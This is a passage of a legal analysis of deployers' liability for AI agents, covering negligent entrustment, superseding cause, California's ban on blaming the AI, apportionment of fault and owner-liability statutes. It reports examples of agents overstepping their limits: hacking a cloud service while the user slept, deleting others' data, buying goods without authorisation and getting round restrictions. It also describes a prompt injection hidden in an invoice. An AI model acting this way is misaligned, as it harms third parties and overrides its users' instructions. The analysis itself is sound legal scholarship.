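Judge Hand's test can show whether an approval step was worth having. Suppose, with invented figures, that losing every record on the shared ordering site would cost other firms $200,000. Without an approval step, the chance of this is 2% a year. A proper approval step costs $1,500 a year and catches nine bad deletions in ten, which lowers the chance to 0.2%.

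The step cuts the expected yearly loss from $4,000 (2% of $200,000) to $400 (0.2% of $200,000), a saving of $3,600. Since it costs $1,500, a reasonable importer would pay for it, and leaving it out would be careless on this test.

The answer changes when the facts do:

| Changed fact | Expected loss the step prevents | Cost of the step | Does the test require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3,600 | $1,500 | Yes |
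| Good backups limit the loss to $50,000 | $900 | $1,500 | No |
| A block on most deletions has already cut the yearly chance to 0.3% | $540 | $1,500 | No |
| Waiting for approval delays urgent orders | $3,600 | $4,000 | No |
| The clerk catches only one bad deletion in ten | $400 | $1,500 | Not in this form |

Approval stops being worthwhile if the yearly chance of the original loss falls below about 0.83%, assuming the clerk catches nine in ten errors. It also stops being worthwhile if the original probabilities hold but the possible loss falls below about $83,000. An importer who relies on backups to justify skipping approval must have working backups.

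The clerk's carelessness doesn't excuse the importer either. Although the clerk's review isn't worth the $1,500 it costs, a careful review at the same price still would be.

Nobody will know the real probability this precisely. If the importer's expert puts it at 0.5% a year and the supplier's puts it at 5%, the same step prevents $900 of expected loss by the first estimate and $9,000 by the second, and the experts will reach opposite conclusions. The calculation is most useful when the answer is the same under either estimate. For example, removing an agent's unused power to delete might take ten minutes, and almost any plausible figures would justify it.

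### What official guidance expects

Singapore has the most detailed official guidance for deployers of agents. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, IMDA asks organisations to choose suitable uses, limit an agent's permissions in advance and make people meaningfully accountable for it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New Governance Frameworks Offer a Roadmap for Managing Risks Unique to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA also recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as before an agent deletes data, sends communications or makes payments. IMDA published the framework in January 2026 and updated it in May with material on automation bias, third-party agents and companies' own experience, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA Updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

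The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on deployers, but the main ones, in Article 26, apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Deployers of these systems must follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system presents a risk as the Act defines it, they must suspend its use and tell the provider and the authorities. This last duty is close to the one in *Casebolt*, but it is a regulatory duty, not a rule about compensation. Article 26 probably would not apply to the importer's agent, because the high-risk categories cover matters such as recruitment, credit scoring and critical infrastructure.

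American federal law has no general equivalent. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes voluntary standards, has a general framework for managing AI risk. Monitaur's *The Autonomy Paradox*, a blog post from a company that sells AI governance software, cites a new NIST document, AI 800-4, on monitoring AI after deployment. A claimant could use the two NIST documents to argue that a careful firm keeps checking an agent after it goes live, but neither specifies how often an importer should read his logs.

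In a negligence case, voluntary guidance is evidence of what a careful person would have done, and the jury can accept or reject it, so a deployer who followed it can still lose. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Hand held tug owners liable for going to sea without working radio receivers, although most of the trade did the same. Ignoring the guidance doesn't necessarily make a deployer negligent either, since he may have had a better safeguard or the recommended one may not have been worth its cost. An American judge may also give a Singaporean document less weight than an American one, particularly if the deployer had no reason to know about it.

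A statute can make it easier to prove that someone should have known of a danger. California requires car owners to make a reasonable effort to find out whether a driver has a valid licence. The state's Court of Appeal held that if an owner skips this check and lets an unlicensed person drive, a jury may find that the owner had constructive knowledge of the driver's incompetence. The importer who skips IMDA's recommended tests has broken no such law, so the supplier must prove by other means that the importer should have known about the fault.

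A statute's purpose also matters. *Richard B. Robb, Jr. v. Peter Franklin Wancowicz* (1998), a Maryland appeal about lent licence plates, distinguishes laws that promote safety from those that merely regulate. A deployer's breach of a record-keeping rule might therefore be weak evidence that he failed to take care to protect the supplier.

What counts as reasonable also changes as guidance develops. Frankfurt Kurnit expects that running a fairly autonomous agent with little oversight may look acceptable today but negligent once best practices settle. A court should judge the original handover by the standards that applied when it happened. But if the importer has a continuing duty, he can't keep relying on those standards after they change.

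### Private individuals

Much of this advice assumes a firm with staff. A private person may have nobody to approve a payment at midnight and may not know how to copy a website for testing. The EU AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, but that doesn't protect them from an ordinary negligence claim.

The IMDA group uses a hypothetical user, Alice, to examine the problem. Alice has a general-purpose assistant from a company. She tells it to ask her before any sensitive or high-impact action, and repeats this with every new task. She then asks it to book a popular class when places open at midnight. The cloud service that holds her details is down, so the agent hacks into it, disrupting the service and exposing other people's data. In its written reasoning, the agent says it would normally have consulted Alice, but she was asleep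 and the class might fill up.

For an agent marketed to the general public, the group considered holding someone like Alice to the standard of a "reasonable non-technical user". This would give her credit for her instruction, even though an engineer would have known that an instruction doesn't block an agent from acting. The group doubted that she should have to watch the agent constantly, which would be a large burden and defeat much of the point of having an agent.

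Pearson's case for protecting ordinary users applies fairly well to Alice, since the company chose the agent's default powers and could make safe settings standard far more easily than she could work them out alone. If every company in the chain disclaims responsibility and courts judge her as they would a firm, she may be held liable for everyone's mistakes despite having the least information.

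But a data leak harms people just as much when a hobbyist causes it. American courts don't usually excuse careless driving because the driver couldn't afford new brakes, and someone who can't make a dangerous thing safe can often choose not to use it. A lower standard for every private individual would also protect skilled amateurs who give powerful agents control of their whole computers. The IMDA group thought sorting users by sophistication could be unwieldy, though it noted that the law can already expect different things of different defendants, as it does with executive and non-executive directors.

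It seems better to keep one standard, reasonable care, and let what counts as reasonable depend on the circumstances. Alice shouldn't have to build a test copy of a cloud service to book an exercise class. She could reasonably be expected to use a card with a low limit, refuse the agent access to accounts it doesn't need, read prominent warnings and switch the agent off after a serious mistake. These precautions take no technical skill, although none of them was certain to prevent the hack. If the agent had never done anything similar and she had no warning that it might, she probably took reasonable care.

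She would have a weaker case if she were the volunteer treasurer of a tennis club and gave the same agent the club's bank login and the details of 600 members. She would still have no IT department, but other people would bear most of the risk, and she could have let the agent prepare payments while keeping the power to send them herself.

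## Proving a wrong, tracing the cause and dividing the loss

An owner who carelessly lends a car is not liable if the driver then does nothing wrong. If he lends it to a known drunk and a cyclist rides into the back of it while it is stopped at a red light, the cyclist has no good claim against him. Many courts therefore require proof that the entrustee was careless too. The supplier would have to show both that the importer should not have given his agent the login and that the deletion was itself a wrong.

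### The missing wrongdoer

An AI agent cannot owe anyone a duty of care, so it cannot be legally negligent. A court that strictly required proof that the agent itself was negligent could dismiss the supplier's claim on that ground alone.

The law on small children suggests a reply. Several states hold that a child under seven cannot be negligent. If entrustment always required a negligent entrustee, a father in one of those states would be safer from liability giving a loaded pistol to a six-year-old than to a sixteen-year-old. A court would be unlikely to accept that. Under section 390, the question is whether the recipient was likely to use the thing in a way that creates an unreasonable risk, and a six-year-old can do that without being at fault. The supplier could argue that it likewise needs to prove only that the agent did something dangerous. But a child is a person, so this reply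 doesn't overcome the Restatement's references to "a third person" and "another".

The harm must also come from the fault that made it careless to hand over the tool. Suppose the importer knew only that his agent deleted records, and the agent then emailed the supplier's confidential prices to a competitor. He is like someone who lends a car to a friend with poor eyesight, only for the friend to fall asleep at the wheel. The supplier would have to persuade the court that both acts came from one broader fault, such as a tendency to go beyond instructions.

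Sometimes the agent's unfitness makes no difference to the loss. If the supplier had wrongly marked its March orders as duplicates, a careful clerk might have deleted them too. To test this, an expert could correct the labels and rerun the agent. If it still deletes the orders, its known fault is the likelier cause. Otherwise, the importer can blame the labels.

### Measuring an agent's carelessness

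A court that requires an underlying wrong could try to judge the agent as if it were a person. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), thinks this is fairly easy for intentional wrongs. If an agent hires a hitman in pursuit of its goal, it has an intention in the sense the law requires, whether or not it is conscious. He thinks "artificial negligence" is much harder to judge. A careless person weighs a risk badly or ignores it, but a model may produce a medical diagnosis without any reasoning that a court could examine.

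One solution is to compare error rates. If competent clerks wrongly delete one record in 10,000 and the agent wrongly deletes three, the agent falls below the standard. Ramakrishnan argues that this comparison becomes circular as professionals adopt the same AI. If nearly every competent doctor uses one diagnostic model, the model's error rate becomes the profession's, and nobody can show that the model is worse than competent doctors.

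Ramakrishnan also argues that general-purpose systems often have no natural comparison group. If an assistant that runs an entire house malfunctions and the house burns down, there is no equivalent human job to compare it with. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but it would have to decide whether they must share its architecture, its tools or the amount of computing power it used, and he finds no sensible way to choose.

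This objection is weaker in the importer's case, because people have long been paid to order stock and pay suppliers. The circularity would become a problem once most clerks used agents for the job. Also, an error rate measures the agent's overall performance, while negligence concerns what somebody did on a particular occasion, so a driver with a perfect record is still careless when she runs a red light.

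Ramakrishnan would rather examine the developer's care than the model's. In one example, a model wrongly identifies a poisonous mushroom as edible for a user. If the model made up the answer, it looks negligent. If it copied the answer from a bad database its developer supplied, it looks reasonable, yet the developer may have been just as careless. The importer could create the same problem by giving his agent an out-of-date list of closed accounts. If the agent followed the list correctly, an entrustment claim could fail for lack of an underlying wrong, even though the importer had been careless.

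### When the behaviour is the evidence

Ramakrishnan proposes a "malfunction doctrine" that would spare some claimants from proving exactly what a developer did wrong. If a model behaved in a clearly flawed way, that alone would be enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury. The jury could find for the claimant without expert evidence of carelessness, but it would not have to.

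Courts already allow similar inferences. Under *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an accident can be evidence of negligence if it is the kind that normally happens because somebody was careless. Many states have a comparable rule for products that obviously malfunction.

Ramakrishnan offers two definitions of a malfunction, which courts could use separately or together. The first covers behaviour close to a human's that would be seriously unlawful and injurious if a human did it, such as a crime or an intentional tort. It would cover an agent that breaks into a haulage company's server to find a delivery date. It probably wouldn't cover the deletion of the supplier's orders, because a clerk who deletes the wrong records by mistake usually hasn't committed a crime. The second definition covers behaviour that violates a clear safety expectation held by users or third parties.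 It probably would cover the deletion, since a firm sharing an ordering site clearly expects its partner's software to leave its orders alone.

The doctrine was designed for developers and suits deployers less well. A break-in suggests that somebody was careless, but the careless party could be the developer that trained the model or the importer who gave it unrestricted internet access. The inference that the deployer was careless is strong when the harm required a power that the task didn't need, and weak when the deployer restricted the agent tightly and it found a flaw that nobody knew about.

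Ramakrishnan supports the doctrine partly because frontier developers know far more about their models than almost everyone else, and many independent experts have ties to those developers. A novice deployer has no such advantage. He does hold the agent's logs and settings, which is a good reason to make him produce them, but not to presume he was careless.

In an entrustment case, the doctrine could also remove the need to prove what the deployer knew, which is central to the claim. A narrower version would fit better, in which the malfunction could substitute for the driver's missing wrong but the supplier would still have to prove that the importer knew, or should have known, about the fault. No court appears to have adopted either version.

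### Whether a later event frees the deployer

Even if the deletion counts as a wrong, the importer may argue that a later event broke the link between his carelessness and the loss. Lawyers call such an event a superseding cause if it is so independent or extraordinary that holding the earlier wrongdoer responsible would be unfair. Most later events don't qualify. Under section 449 of the Second Restatement, another person's act, "whether innocent, negligent, intentionally tortious, or criminal", does not free the defendant if the likelihood of that act is what made his conduct careless. This is why a drunk driver's bad driving doesn't excuse the person who lent him the car.

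The importer might argue that he set a harmless goal and the agent chose a harmful way to reach it. *Acting with AI* (2026) describes the puzzle as whether the one acting is the person who gave the instruction, the developer or the system that selected the path. The paper does not treat an AI system as a person's full partner in acting, morally or legally. If the agent is not a full partner, it is difficult to treat its choice like a stranger's free decision, and the importer ran the agent precisely so that it would choose the steps.

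His argument depends on how extraordinary the choice was. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, a white paper from Stanford's Center for Legal Informatics, tested how an agent responds to obstacles. In 50 trials, they told it to build a working server program with a login system, then introduced missing software, file-permission errors, clashing network ports and corrupted settings. The agent never changed its goal and almost never repeated a failed command unchanged. It succeeded more often when it faced all four problems than when the problems were mild, apparently because small fixes were useless and it had to start over with a new approach.

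Writing about criminal recklessness, Gervais and Nay conclude that deployers can no longer dismiss such an agent's harmful behaviour as wholly accidental. The experiment only partly supports this, because most of its obstacles were technical faults, not prohibitions. It shows that agents persist but gives less evidence about whether they break rules. Anthropic's incidents provide some of that evidence, because its models did get round real restrictions. An importer who knew about those incidents would struggle to argue that a similar act was extraordinary.

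Calling the agent a driver also helps the importer on causation. If the supplier instead calls it a faulty machine that the importer chose to run, nobody else has made a choice that could break the causal link.

The deployer has a better argument when an outsider attacks the agent, because a real person has deliberately done wrong. Suppose a stranger emails the importer's agent an invoice with hidden text telling it to forward the supplier's price list, and the agent does so. American courts have long disagreed about a similar case, in which a driver leaves the keys in an unlocked car and a thief takes it and hits somebody. Many treat the theft as a superseding cause, while others let a jury decide, especially if the car was left where theft was likely.

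The importer's liability depends on why the handover was careless. If it was careless because he gave an agent that obeys strangers' emails access to confidential prices, the attack was the danger he should have guarded against, and under section 449 it would not shield him from liability. He would be much less likely to be liable if the stranger had broken into the developer's servers and replaced the model, since sensible limits on the agent's permissions are not meant to prevent that. If he had known only that the agent deleted records, the attack would also have little to do with what made the handover careless.

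### Laws against blaming the AI

In California, a deployer cannot use as a defence the claim that the agent acted alone. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars this defence through section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, which LASST relies on against OpenAI. The ban covers hobbyists as well as companies. Defendants may still present other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability or the fault of other people or entities.

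Applied to the importer, the section would probably work like this:

| What he wants to argue | Whether he may argue it |
|---|---|
| "The agent decided to delete the orders, so I'm not liable." | No |
| "Nobody could have expected this agent to delete anything." | Yes, as evidence about foreseeability |
| "The orders had already vanished in a server fault." | Yes, as evidence about causation |
| "The developer removed a safeguard without telling me." | Yes, as evidence of the developer's fault |
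| "The supplier ignored two warnings to make backups." | Yes, as evidence of the supplier's fault |
| "The jury should put 30% of the fault on the agent." | Probably not, because the agent is not a "person or entity" |

The same log could support both the first and second arguments. If it shows that the agent invented a strange plan nobody requested, the importer can use it as evidence that he could not have foreseen the plan. But he can't ask the jury to excuse him on the ground that the agent came up with the plan itself.

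The section's list of permitted evidence addresses a complaint about an earlier draft. TechNet, a technology industry group, and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude any evidence about an AI's behaviour, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). The committee replied that claimants would still have to prove every element of their claims. It also found no example of a defendant who had won by blaming an autonomous AI.

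In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline tried to avoid liability by arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay him $812.02.

*When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the California law is narrow and does not create strict liability. The law also leaves the supplier's main difficulty in place, because the importer could still argue that entrustment requires a negligent entrustee and that software cannot be negligent. That argument is that the claim lacks a required element, not that the AI caused the harm by itself.

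Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 has a similar but narrower rule. A business accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection laws cannot defend itself by saying that generative AI made the statement or committed the act. The rule would not help the supplier in an ordinary negligence case.

Gervais and Nay offer a broader theory of why these defences should fail. They argue that a court can deny that an AI is a legal person and still attribute its conduct to the people behind it, so that the AI is "the means of attribution, not its target". Without such attribution, they argue, every human involved could escape liability by pointing to the machine's autonomy.

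They would treat an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose after considering five factors:

- how much the system decided for itself
- whether it kept pursuing its goal past obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain what it did
- how risky the setting was, and how vulnerable the people in it were

Lee and colleagues point out that these factors are not yet a recognised legal test. If courts adopted them, they could supply the missing wrong in an entrustment case. But Gervais and Nay rely heavily on the rule that makes employers liable for their employees' wrongs, whether or not they knew an employee was unfit. If a court applied that rule to software, there would be no need for entrustment.

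Their theory also fits developers better than deployers. They distinguish AI from animals because nobody engineers an animal, whereas an AI's conduct can be traced to design choices. The developer makes most of those choices. The importer wrote one line of instructions and set some permissions, so he is more like someone looking after a dog that another person trained.

### Losses that entrustment may not cover

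Courts developed entrustment law around injured people and wrecked cars, but most of the reported harm from AI agents involves data, money, reputations or computer security. Section 390 is limited to physical harm. The economic-loss rule also generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss, unless the claimant has a special relationship with the defendant, such as one in which the defendant invited the claimant to rely on his work.

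If the importer's agent sends a bad command that makes a robot knock over the supplier's shelves, the supplier can claim for the shelves and for sales lost during repairs. If the agent instead sends a false stock figure that leads the supplier to turn customers away, the supplier may lose the same sales and recover nothing.

Ramakrishnan illustrates the rule with a stock trader who also trains parrots. One parrot escapes and says clever-sounding things about the market, and a listener follows its advice and loses money. The trader owes the listener nothing, even if he could have foreseen the loss. Ramakrishnan then imagines an AI agent that defrauds a stranger to keep its user's online business profitable. The agent's developer seems far more blameworthy than the parrot's owner, but the usual rule treats them the same way. Ramakrishnan calls gaps like this "remedial black holes".

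A New York case helps the supplier somewhat. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), the state's highest court allowed a negligent-supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders, although their loss was purely financial. The majority emphasised that the bank knew, or should have known, from his past behaviour that he was a particular fraud risk. Ramakrishnan uses the case to argue for a duty on developers, but its facts are closer to those of a deployer who keeps running an agent after a bad incident. It is also only one state's decision, and it concerned a human employee who committed fraud, whereas the agent in the supplier's case only made a mistake with orders. A dissenting judge thought the ordinary economic-loss rule should have defeated even the claim against the bank.

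The supplier's claim for the deleted orders depends largely on whether the court treats data as property. If it does, the supplier can claim the cost of rebuilding the records and probably the lost sales that followed. If it doesn't, both are purely financial losses. In that case, the two firms' contract may matter more than tort law, because it may already settle who pays when one of them damages the shared site.

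A deployer whose agent wastes his money has no entrustment claim, because he did the entrusting himself. OpenAI's Operator ordered eggs without a reporter's authorisation, and Haykel warns that the same safeguard failure might have allowed much larger purchases. The reporter's complaint about that failure would be against OpenAI as the developer.

Defamation law has its own rules about truth, fault and who counts as a publisher, and courts are usually reluctant to let a claimant harmed by a false statement avoid them by suing for negligence. If an agent attacks a programmer in a blog post, the programmer would normally do better to sue the deployer for defamation. According to Ramakrishnan, some courts have considered a general duty not to damage reputations carelessly, but only occasionally and hesitantly.

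An agent can also break into a computer without damaging anything. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a model repeatedly enters a company's database, and the company has to spend heavily to investigate and protect itself. A human who did this might violate the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but the company may have no claim under ordinary tort law. In *Intel Corp. v. Hamidi* (2003), California's Supreme Court held that unwanted emails were not a trespass to Intel's computers, because they did not damage the computers or impair how they worked. A claim over the publication of private facts is also difficult, because it currently requires recklessness, not just carelessness.

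Ramakrishnan would fill these gaps with a new duty on developers to take reasonable care not to release agents that commit what would be crimes or intentional torts if a human did them. He suggests others in the supply chain might have more limited duties. A comparable duty on deployers would help a company whose database the importer's agent had entered. It would not help the supplier much, because deleting the wrong orders is usually a mistake, not a crime. The first definition of a malfunction wouldn't help the supplier much for the same reason.

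### Where jurors put the AI's share of the blame

If the supplier proves its case, the jury may have to divide the fault into percentages, but it can't assign any to the software. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested what people do with the share they would have given the software in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*. They call the company that built and ran the AI the "deployer" and the person who gave it a task and a password the "user". Here, those are the developer and the deployer, respectively.

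The study's 199 participants, all in the United States and with at least a bachelor's degree, each received two of four scenarios. The scenario closest to the importer's case involves a restaurant owner who shares a web server with his neighbour's electronics shop. He gives an AI agent the server password and asks it to fix his slow website, without mentioning the neighbour's files. The agent finds that the server is full and deletes old order data without asking, which costs the neighbour $100,000. The neighbour had ignored two emails recommending backups and clear labels.

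Participants in the experiment first divided fault among the victim, the developer, the deployer and the AI. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. Finally, they learned how their percentages would affect what each party paid or received, and could change their answers.

In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one scenario. One of them thought it deserved most of the blame "because it deleted important business data without checking with anyone first". In the lost-data scenario, 37% of answers assigned some fault to the AI.

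In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), the developer did not take on all of the AI's share in the second phase. Of those 71, only the victim's share rose in 23, only the deployer's in 31, and both in 17. The 73% figure is based on the assumption that the developer should take on the AI's whole share. If everyone's share should instead grow in proportion, the victim or the deployer took more than expected in only 26 of 95 answers (27%).

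The result suggests that jurors may hold a deployer like the importer, or even the supplier, responsible for something they think the software did. Real juries might do so less often, because they hear lawyers' arguments and deliberate together, and a verdict form would not normally include an option to blame the AI.

Learning about the effect on compensation changed few verdicts. Only 10 of 258 answers (3.9%) crossed the legal threshold participants had just learned about, compared with 3 of 131 (2.3%) in the comparison group. One participant lowered the neighbour's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for him to keep his compensation.

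### Who pays a $100,000 loss

Suppose the jury finds that the supplier lost $100,000 and assigns 10% of the fault to the supplier, 20% to the developer and 70% to the importer. Most states reduce an award by the claimant's share of the fault, so the supplier can recover at most $90,000.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share, so the developer owes $20,000 and the importer $70,000. If the importer is bankrupt, the supplier gets only $20,000. Under joint and several liability, the supplier can collect the full $90,000 from either defendant, so the developer has to pay all of it and bears the risk that the importer can't reimburse the $70,000.

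Moving the AI's share can change these sums considerably. In a different scenario, three participants in the experiment all first assigned 10% to the victim, 40% to the developer, 35% to the deployer and 15% to the AI. Each then divided the AI's share in a different way, and the table shows what each division would mean for a $100,000 loss.

| Victim / developer / deployer | Victim receives if everyone can pay | If the deployer is bankrupt, under several liability | If the deployer is bankrupt, under joint liability |
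|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 55% / 35% | $90,000 | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12% / 47% / 41% | $88,000 | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25% / 30% / 45% | $75,000 | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Some states impose joint liability only on a defendant with more than half of the fault. In those states, the developer would owe $90,000 under the first division but only its own $47,000 under the second. In the few states that still bar any claimant who is even slightly at fault, the victim would receive nothing under any of the three divisions.

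Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for companies and users who together cause a single loss by carelessly deploying or using generative AI. This would protect the supplier if the importer went bankrupt, but the supplier would still lose money when jurors assign it the AI's share.

In ordinary entrustment cases, the driver usually has a share of the fault. Tennessee's supreme court held in *Ali v. Fisher* (2004) that a careless lender is not automatically liable for the driver's share, so a jury has to divide the fault between them. If an AI agent takes the driver's place, there is nobody to pay that share, and the court has to reassign it. The strongest candidate is the person who carelessly put the agent in that position, though the developer may deserve part of the share if its own carelessness contributed.

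A jury can assign a share of responsibility to an outsider who hijacks the agent, but the supplier may never find him. Suppose the loss is $100,000 and the jury assigns 60% to the outsider, 30% to the importer and 10% to the supplier. Under simple several liability, the importer pays $30,000. The Third Restatement recommends making a defendant liable for the wrongdoer's share as well if his carelessness consisted of failing to protect someone from a specific risk of deliberate wrongdoing. The importer would then owe $90,000.

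Nguyen and colleagues explain that a 2026 Colorado law, which replaces the state's earlier AI Act, divides fault between developers and deployers according to how much each was to blame. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and applies only to claims under the state's antidiscrimination law over "consequential decisions" that covered automated systems materially influenced. It would not cover an agent that deletes a supplier's orders, so Colorado's general rules on fault would still determine what the importer owed.

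## How vehicle-owner statutes make owners pay without fault

To make the owner pay, people hurt by borrowed cars in the 1920s had to prove what the owner knew about the driver. The driver was plainly to blame but often had no money. A few states responded by making owners pay whenever someone they had allowed to drive caused a crash by driving carelessly. Under these rules, it doesn't matter how carefully the owner chose the driver.

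### Why entrustment was not enough for cars

New York passed its first owner statute in 1924. Before that, according to the appeals court in *Shepard v. Power* (FindLaw), an owner who lent a car had to pay for the borrower's careless driving only when the borrower was out on the owner's business, as an employee or agent. A victim could still sue for negligent entrustment, but many careless drivers have no bad history for an owner to discover. The legislature wanted victims to have "a financially responsible insured person" to claim against.

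Florida's courts reached a similar rule without a statute. In the Florida Supreme Court's *S. Cotton Oil Co. v. Anderson* (1920), a company let its cashier, Barrow, drive its car to the bank and to lunch each day in Pensacola. One day after lunch, he drove out of his way to the house of a young woman he often took to work, and hit a motorcyclist, L. J. Anderson, while on an errand for her. The company admitted that Barrow had driven negligently but denied that it had to pay for harm he caused on a personal errand.

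The court upheld Anderson's $7,500 verdict. It relied partly on *Dixon v Bell*, reasoning that judges already held owners of loaded guns, locomotives and streetcars responsible for how those things were used. It considered a car on the road a deadly machine, though one in a garage was almost "as harmless as canary birds". A leading textbook had denied that cars were so dangerous, citing figures from 1905, when they caused five of the 3,482 deaths reported to Chicago's coroner. By 1919 cars were killing 420 people a year in the surrounding county. Two justices dissented, arguing that Anderson had pleaded a different theory and that only the legislature should create such a liability.

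Insurance made it easier to justify holding owners liable when they had done nothing wrong. In *Aurbach v. Gallina* (2000), Justice Pariente quotes an earlier Florida decision that the person who hands over the car is best placed to make sure "there will be adequate resources" to pay for a crash. An owner can buy a policy before anyone is hurt, but a pedestrian can't control whether the car that hits her is insured. Florida did not require drivers to have liability insurance in 1920, as Justice Couriel noted in *Emerson v. Lambert* (2023), and passed its first law on such insurance only in 1947. Compulsory insurance has since made victims less dependent on owner liability for compensation, but minimum policies are far too small to cover a serious injury.

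### The parts of an owner rule

Owner liability depends on having a property interest in the vehicle, while negligent entrustment depends on the decision to hand it over. In one Florida case that Pariente describes, an aunt was liable for her nephew's driving even though she took title to the car only to help him finance it and had nothing more to do with it. But the father in *Aurbach* was not liable for his adult daughter's crash, although he and his wife had bought the car with joint funds, because the title was in his wife's name and he had no other property interest in it. New York also treats anyone who has exclusive use of a vehicle for more than 30 days as an owner, according to Counsel Stack's *Hassan v. Montuori*.

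An owner can give permission to drive without saying anything, for instance by leaving a spare key where the family knows to find it. Florida courts interpret permission very broadly. Couriel quotes a 1937 decision under which an owner who has once consented is liable "no matter where the driver goes, stops, or starts".

California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 720* (Judicial Council of California, 2025), requires the claimant to prove that the driver was negligent, that the defendant owned the vehicle and that the defendant gave the driver permission to use it. An owner who did nothing wrong can therefore be liable, but only if the driver was negligent. If the driver faints without warning, neither the driver nor the owner normally has to pay.

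The three states differ most in how much an owner can owe. The limits below come from Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 17151*, the New York State Senate's *Negligence in use or operation of vehicle attributable to owner* (2023) and the Florida Senate's *Definitions; minimum insurance required* (2024). Florida's column shows the limits for a private person who lends a car.

| Most an owner can owe, as owner | California | New York | Florida |
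|---|---|---|---|
| One person hurt or killed | $15,000 | No cap | $100,000 |
| Everyone hurt in one crash | $30,000 | No cap | $300,000 |
| Damage to property | $5,000 | No cap | $50,000 |
| Extra, if the driver has too little insurance | None | Not needed | Up to $500,000, for economic losses only |

Florida's extra layer of liability applies when the driver has no insurance or has less than $500,000 of combined cover. The owner can subtract whatever the driver or the driver's insurer pays. Except for rental companies, Florida does not cap the liability of businesses that use their vehicles in their ordinary commercial work, so the owner of a plumber's van can owe far more than the owner of a family car.

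California's caps used to equal the minimum insurance a driver had to carry. The state raised that minimum in January 2025, to $30,000 for one injured person, but left the owner's cap at $15,000, according to the California Assembly Committee on Insurance's *AB 2361* (2026).

Owner liability works like a guarantee of somebody else's debt. In California, the claimant must also sue the driver if the court can get jurisdiction over him, and must try to collect from the driver's property first (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 17152*). An owner who has paid can then recover the whole amount from the driver (Public.Law, *Vehicle Code section 17153*). This right is worth little if the driver has no money, which is the situation the guarantee is meant to cover. An owner whose driver was software would not have even that claim, and would have to seek repayment from the developer.

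### One crash in three states

Suppose a teacher lends her car to a neighbour for the weekend. He has no insurance or savings, and she knows of no problems with his driving. He runs a red light and injures a cyclist. The cyclist's medical bills and lost wages total $200,000, and a jury values the cyclist's pain at $50,000.

In California the teacher owes the cyclist $15,000, or 6% of the $250,000 loss. In New York she owes all of it. In Florida she owes $100,000 under the ordinary cap, and the extra layer adds only economic losses. Her total depends on which losses count towards the first $100,000, and the wording of the statute does not settle that. If the award for pain counts towards it, the extra layer covers the remaining $150,000 and she owes $250,000. If medical bills use up the first $100,000, the extra layer covers only the other $100,000 of economic losses and she owes $200,000.

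The type of loss can matter as much as its size. If the cyclist's losses had been $50,000 in bills and wages and $200,000 for pain, the Florida owner would have owed at most $150,000, because the extra layer doesn't cover pain.

Suppose the cyclist can prove that the neighbour had two drunk-driving convictions, that the teacher knew about them, and that he smelled of drink when she gave him the keys. If drink contributed to the crash, this is negligent entrustment, and the caps do not limit the teacher's liability for her own carelessness. Plaintiff Magazine (2020) explains that California's limit does not apply to an owner who was independently negligent. Florida's statute expressly preserves an owner's liability for her own negligence.

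| What the teacher may owe on the $250,000 loss | California | New York | Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| As owner only | $15,000 | $250,000 | $200,000 to $250,000 |
| With negligent entrustment proved | Up to $250,000 | $250,000 | Up to $250,000 |

The jury may still divide the fault. In California, each negligent defendant is liable for the whole economic loss but only for their own share of the award for pain. If the jury put 40% of the fault on the teacher, she would be liable for the full $200,000 in economic loss and $20,000 for pain because of her own negligence, which is more than fourteen times what she would have owed as owner.

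Entrustment is therefore most useful to a claimant where owner liability is most limited. In New York, the cyclist would have little reason to investigate what the teacher knew. In California, her lawyer would spend much of the case on it, as happened after a driver named Wells ran a red light in a borrowed car. Porter Simon's *Liability for Letting Someone Drive Your Car* describes the owner's $15,000 as the easy part of that claim. The entrustment claim, which had no such limit, was harder.

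A cap on owner liability can leave much of a large judgment unpaid. In *Emerson*, a 21-year-old driving his father's car hit a motorcyclist and left him quadriplegic. The judgment came to about $18.9 million after deductions, of which the father, as owner, owed $600,000. The motorcyclist tried to avoid the cap by also suing the driver's mother, who used the car every day and had agreed to lend it. A jury found that she had borrowed the car from her husband and lent it to their son, and the trial judge held her liable for the full $18.9 million. The appeal courts reversed because the father, as the car's owner, was already liable for the same loan. To recover more from either parent, the motorcyclist would have had to prove that parent's own negligence.

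The place of the crash matters too. In *Vita v. Hertz Corp* (2003), a claimant sought unlimited liability under New York law for an accident in California. New York's Appellate Division applied California's $15,000 cap because the rental car had never been used in New York. Such a rule will be harder to apply to an AI agent whose deployer, server and victim are in three different states.

### The Graves Amendment

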